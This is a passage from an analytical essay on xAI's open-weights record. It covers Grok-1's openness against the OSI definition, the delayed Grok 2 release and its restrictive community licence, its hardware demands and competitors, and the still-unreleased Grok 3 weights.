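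A harsher word for such a gesture is open-washing, which *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (Smith, Patel and colleagues, 2026) describes as marketing a system as open while withholding key parts that outsiders need to examine or reuse it. The paper uses the Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI as a reference point. That definition, published in October 2024, seven months after the Grok release, requires that anyone be able to use, study, modify and share the system for any purpose. The developer need not publish all the training data but must give "sufficiently detailed information" about it. xAI's phrase "a large amount of text data" does not meet that requirement, so Grok-1 falls short on study, although its licence covers use, modification and sharing.

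xAI stated in its own documents what it was releasing and used the term "open-weights", but Musk promised in his post to "open source Grok", which a reader could easily take to mean the chatbot and everything behind it. One person on Slashdot asked whether the download would give the same answers as the real Grok and whether it included all the training data. The answer to both was no. Lee and colleagues argue for using the term open-washing more carefully, because r/LocalLLaMA's members know what is missing from partly open releases and discuss it at length. That seems right for the forum, but Musk was addressing a much larger public, most of whom had never heard of a base model.

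A more open release already existed. In February 2024 the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit in Seattle, released OLMo, a family of language models, the largest of which then had 7 billion parameters. Ai2 published the weights under Apache 2.0, along with the training data, the training code and hundreds of snapshots taken during training. Lee and colleagues call OLMo "fully open". It would satisfy the strictest purists on the forum and also fits on an ordinary graphics card.

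Publishing the training data is useful even to people who will never train a model. xAI could not rule out that Grok-1's training data included the test questions behind its reported scores. With OLMo, anyone can check by searching the training text. Outsiders would also like to know how much of Grok's training text came from other companies' models. At the trial in April 2026, OpenAI's lawyer asked Musk whether xAI had used OpenAI's models to train Grok, and he answered "Partly". His answer does not show that Grok-1 in particular was trained using them, and nobody outside xAI can find out without the data.

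OLMo is not an entirely fair standard, though, because it was a far weaker model than Grok-1 and came from a non-profit research institute with no product to protect. Full openness would not have let the forum rebuild Grok-1 either. Lee and colleagues cite an argument by Widder, West and Whittaker that even "maximally open" releases leave development to those with a data centre. Fully open projects also usually get less attention and use than the big companies' models, as Smith and colleagues point out.

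## From Grok 2 to Grok 3: promises and releases

If the Grok-1 release was the start of a policy, xAI should have kept opening its models after the lawsuit left the headlines. Musk said several times that it would. Since March 2024, xAI has released the weights of one more of its main language models, Grok 2, later than he promised and under a stricter licence than Grok-1's. He said Grok 3's weights would follow around February 2026, but xAI does not seem to have released them yet.

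### The wait for Grok 2

On 4 October 2024 Musk wrote on X that xAI would open its models, "including weights and everything". In the same post he wrote, "As we create the next version, we open source the prior version", and gave the example of Grok-1, which he said xAI had opened when it released Grok 2. TechRadar's *Elon Musk says Grok 2 is going open source* reprinted the post.

Musk got the dates wrong in a way that understated xAI's record. The company released Grok-1's weights in March 2024, five months before Grok 2 came out. But between the two, xAI announced Grok-1.5 on 28 March 2024 and kept it proprietary, according to the release list in systems-analysis.ru's wiki article *Grok (xAI)* (2026). So xAI had already broken the rule once when Musk stated it. "Everything" was also an exaggeration, since the company had withheld Grok-1's training data and training code.

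Musk repeated the promise on 17 February 2025, at the launch of Grok 3, but this time with conditions. The Independent quoted him as saying that xAI would open the last version when the next was "fully out", and Grok 2 when Grok 3 was "mature and stable", probably within a few months. Only xAI could decide when Grok 3 was stable. In April the company began selling access to Grok 3 through an API, which lets other people's programs send requests to the model. On 9 July it released Grok 4. Under the October rule, Grok 3 was now due to be opened too, but xAI had not yet opened Grok 2.

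On 5 August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss, a pair of models under Apache 2.0, the licence xAI had used for Grok-1. They were OpenAI's first open-weight language models since GPT-2 in 2019. The day after the release, Musk, who had sued OpenAI for being closed, promised to open Grok 2 the following week. The only model xAI had opened by then dated from 2023. As in March 2024, the evidence that a quarrel with OpenAI prompted the announcement is circumstantial, but this is the second such coincidence.

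xAI put the Grok 2 weights on Hugging Face on Saturday 23 August, about a week late and six months after the Grok 3 launch. That weekend, Reuters reported that xAI had promised to do the same for Grok 3 in roughly six months (Dey, 2025, *Musk says xAI open sources Grok 2.5*). Musk called the released model Grok 2.5, and most headlines followed him, but xAI labels it Grok 2.

### A stricter licence

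xAI did not use Apache 2.0 this time. It wrote its own terms, the xAI Community License, and revised them on 4 November 2025. The Decoder's *xAI has released Grok 2 as an open model* summarised the August version: research and non-commercial use is free, commercial use must follow xAI's guidelines, nobody may use Grok 2 to train other large models, and anyone who redistributes it must credit xAI. The November text, xAI (2025), keeps all four terms. It has a new date but no list of changes, so it is hard to tell what xAI altered, and the revision evidently did not loosen the main restrictions.

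The Grok 2 licence restricts commercial use less than some reports suggested. Beebom's *Elon Musk Open-Sources Grok 2.5; Pledges Grok 3 Release in Six Months* wrongly called it non-commercial. A business may use Grok 2 if it and its affiliates follow xAI's Acceptable Use Policy, which requires users to obey the law, respect guardrails, and avoid harming people or property or misleading others. A later clause holds every user to the same policy, including hobbyists, so businesses take on few extra obligations. Apache 2.0 has no such policy. xAI publishes the Grok 2 policy on its website and could rewrite it after somebody has built a product on the model. The requirement to respect guardrails might also be awkward for the r/LocalLLaMA members who want models that never refuse a request.

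The ban on training other models is a bigger departure. Users may not use Grok 2, anything derived from it, or its outputs to "train, create, or improve" any large language model or general-purpose AI model, except when modifying xAI's own. Apache 2.0 allowed all of this with Grok-1. The ban rules out distillation, which means training one model, usually a smaller one, on text generated by another. The clause seems inconsistent with xAI's own practice, since Musk testified that the company had partly used OpenAI's models to train Grok. Meta's Llama 2 licence had a similar ban, but Meta relaxed it in July 2024 to let people train other models on Llama's outputs.

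The text also contradicts itself. The ownership clause states that the agreement "does not impose any restrictions or obligations" on the use of outputs, but two clauses earlier the agreement forbids training on them. A hobbyist could cite the ownership clause with some justification, but a company's lawyers would probably assume that the ban holds because it is more specific.

In addition to the notices that Apache 2.0 requires, xAI makes anyone who distributes the model display "Powered by xAI" prominently in the product or its documentation.

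The clauses about losing the licence got less attention and may matter more. Unlike Apache 2.0, xAI's licence is "revocable". It ends at once if the user breaks the terms, and the user must then delete every copy. It also ends for anyone who sues claiming that the model infringes a patent or copyright, unless they are responding to a lawsuit the other side filed first. Under Apache 2.0, a person who brings a patent suit over the software loses only the patent rights that came with it. For example, a novelist who sued xAI for training on her books could keep using Grok-1 but would have to delete Grok 2.

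### Open source or merely available

Grok 2 is not open source by the Open Source Initiative's definition, because its licence prohibits using it to train other models. Grok-1 satisfied the purists who judge a release by its licence, but Grok 2 satisfies neither them nor those who want the training data. Smol AI's *a quiet day* (2025), the AINews edition for that weekend, reported that people on X had called the licence highly restrictive and "dead on arrival" for truly open use.

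The European Open Source AI Index, a database that grades models on what their makers disclose, lists the weights of Grok 2's chat model as available but reports no base model, training code or information about the data. For Grok-1, xAI had published the base model but not the chatbot. The Grok 2 release therefore suited people who wanted to talk to the model, but not those who wanted a base model for their own fine-tuning. In its model card for Grok 2, xAI suggests asking the model its name as a first test and tells users to expect the answer "Grok". Grok-1 had not given that answer when somebody asked who it was.

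A pragmatist could reply that hardly any of this affects someone at home. The licence lets people run, modify and fine-tune Grok 2, and share the results or charge for them. Few hobbyists will ever train a foundation model, and xAI is unlikely to pursue anyone over a file on a private disk. Many members of r/LocalLLaMA had accepted Meta's restrictions for much the same reasons.

The reply is convincing for people who only run models, but weaker for those who build with them, because hobbyists often fine-tune a small model on the output of a large one, which this licence forbids. It also depends on Grok 2 being worth the trouble when other models came with fewer conditions.

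Outlook Business' *Elon Musk's xAI Open-Sources Grok 2.5* reported that researchers and regulators were wary of spreading powerful weights after a series of controversies over Grok, including a recent spike in hateful output. But that output came from newer versions than the 2024 model xAI was releasing, and stronger models were already free to download by August 2025.

### What it took to run Grok 2

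Dell's catalogue of Hugging Face models lists Grok 2 at 269.5 billion parameters, about 14% fewer than Grok-1. The download was still larger, at about 500 gigabytes in 42 files, because xAI published the weights at 16 bits each instead of 8. In the model card, xAI warns that the download may fail and advises users to keep retrying.

xAI had divided the files for eight graphics cards and asked for more than 40 gigabytes of VRAM on each. Its launch command converts the weights to 8 bits, which brings them down to about 270 gigabytes, or 34 per card, and leaves some room for working memory. That is roughly half the VRAM that Asif and colleagues had recommended for Grok-1. It is still a data-centre machine, and Dell lists the model for a server built around Nvidia's H100 cards.

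The important version for home users came from Unsloth, a company that makes compressed copies of open models. Its 3-bit file was 118 gigabytes and fit on a Mac with 128 gigabytes of memory. Unsloth reported 5 or more tokens a second, about as fast as most people read. An enthusiast with an expensive computer could therefore have a conversation with Grok 2, which nobody could really do with Grok-1 on any hardware.

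Grok 2 runs more slowly than its size would suggest. Like Grok-1, it sends each token to two of eight experts, but Smol AI's digest noted that it also has an unusual extra path that acts like a shared expert and processes every token. Including that path, Grok 2 has about 115 billion active parameters per token, based on the dimensions in xAI's configuration file, compared with 79 billion for Grok-1. At 3 bits, the processor has to read about 50 gigabytes for every token, so an ordinary desktop would produce fewer than two tokens a second. A recent high-end Mac reads its memory several times faster, and a PC owner can speed up the model by keeping most of the constantly used parts on a graphics card.

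### The competition in August 2025

By then other developers were making models with far fewer active parameters. Beebom named Qwen 3, DeepSeek V3.1, Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5, all from Chinese companies, as the leading open models. The table compares them and the larger of the two gpt-oss models with Grok 2. All figures except Grok 2's come from the models' developers.

| Model | Total parameters | Active per token | Licence |
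|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 2 | 270 billion | about 115 billion | xAI Community License |
| gpt-oss-120b | 117 billion | 5 billion | Apache 2.0 |
| Qwen3-235B | 235 billion | 22 billion | Apache 2.0 |
| GLM-4.5 | 355 billion | 32 billion | MIT |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 671 billion | 37 billion | MIT |
| Kimi K2 | 1 trillion | 32 billion | modified MIT |

MIT is another short permissive licence, about as free as Apache 2.0. Every rival in the table needs at most a third of Grok 2's arithmetic per token, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b needs less than a twentieth. It also fits on the same 128-gigabyte Mac with about half the memory to spare.

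Grok 2 was not better either. When xAI launched it in August 2024, the company reported a score of 56% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. A year later, OpenAI reported 80% for gpt-oss-120b. The comparison somewhat favors OpenAI's model because it works through a problem at length before answering and Grok 2 does not, but users could have that ability for free. Open models had advanced a lot in that year. Jiang reported in *Elon Musk’s xAI joins open-source AI race against China* that Musk himself presented Grok 2 as xAI's best model of the previous year.

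Size alone no longer put hobbyists off. The same edition of Smol AI's digest describes someone loading a 480-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on a Mac with a stack of fast external drives. The digest's section on r/LocalLLaMA and a smaller sister forum has no thread about Grok 2. The most popular post there, with a score of 378, was about a forthcoming video model from Alibaba, and the next, with 309, was about InternVL3.5, a family of models that handle images as well as text. Commenters thanked InternVL's developers for publishing the base model and snapshots from several stages of training, which xAI had withheld. The digest is reasonable evidence of what members were enthusiastic about, but it picks out only a handful of threads, so they may well have discussed Grok 2 at length elsewhere.

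Grok 2 seems to have had modest use. Hugging Face at one point counted 9,066 downloads in a month, seven fine-tuned versions and ten quantized ones. None of the site's partner hosting companies offered the model, though 92 people had asked for it. The licence may have deterred some hosts, but Grok 2 would be hard to sell under any licence because it costs more to run than better models.

### Grok 3

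Six months from 23 August 2025 was late February 2026. On 8 February, somebody asked Musk on X whether xAI would make Grok 3 openly available, and he answered "Yes". TechBriefly's *Elon Musk confirms xAI will open source Grok 3 model* (2026) says that this "fulfills" his pledge, but his answer only repeated the pledge, and the article mentions no download.

No open-weight release of Grok 3 seems to have followed. The wiki's release list still described the model as proprietary in July 2026. LLM Reference's *Grok 3*, an entry in a model database, lists the weights as "Not released" and recommends Grok 4.7 instead, so somebody updated it after that model came out on 21 September. Neither source is authoritative, and xAI has not announced that it dropped the plan. Still, a release would have been big news, and volunteers would have posted compressed copies within days. As of early December 2026,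 the promised release appears to be more than nine months overdue.

xAI has meanwhile withdrawn the model from developers. xAI's *Migration Guides* announced that it would retire Grok 3 from the API on 15 May 2026. Requests addressed to Grok 3 would still work, but Grok 4.3 would answer them. For most customers that was probably an improvement, since the newer model was also cheaper. For anyone who had tuned their prompts to Grok 3's habits, it was the kind of change that r/LocalLLaMA's members had complained about with ChatGPT.

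The retirement also weakens one possible excuse for the delay, that xAI was still earning money from API access to Grok 3. Another is that the weights might reveal techniques xAI still uses in its models. Or Grok 3 may be so large that few people could run it. Claims that it has 2.7 trillion parameters circulate online, but xAI has never disclosed the number. If that figure were right, even a 3-bit version would be about a terabyte, and most of the forum would be unable to run it, as with Grok-1.

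xAI did open other things in 2026, and it is easy to confuse them with a model release. In January it published the code that chooses which posts people see on X. In July it released Grok Build, a coding agent that runs on a programmer's computer and calls on a language model to write and edit software, under Apache 2.0. That release followed a researcher's report that the program had been uploading users' entire code repositories to xAI's cloud storage. Willison (2026) went through the published code and found remnants of the upload feature, apparently disabled.

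Publishing Grok Build's code was useful because anyone can now check what the program sends. But Grok Build is the software around a model, and its code does not include the weights of Grok 3 or any other Grok model. xAI also has a model named Grok Build 0.1, which the wiki lists as proprietary.
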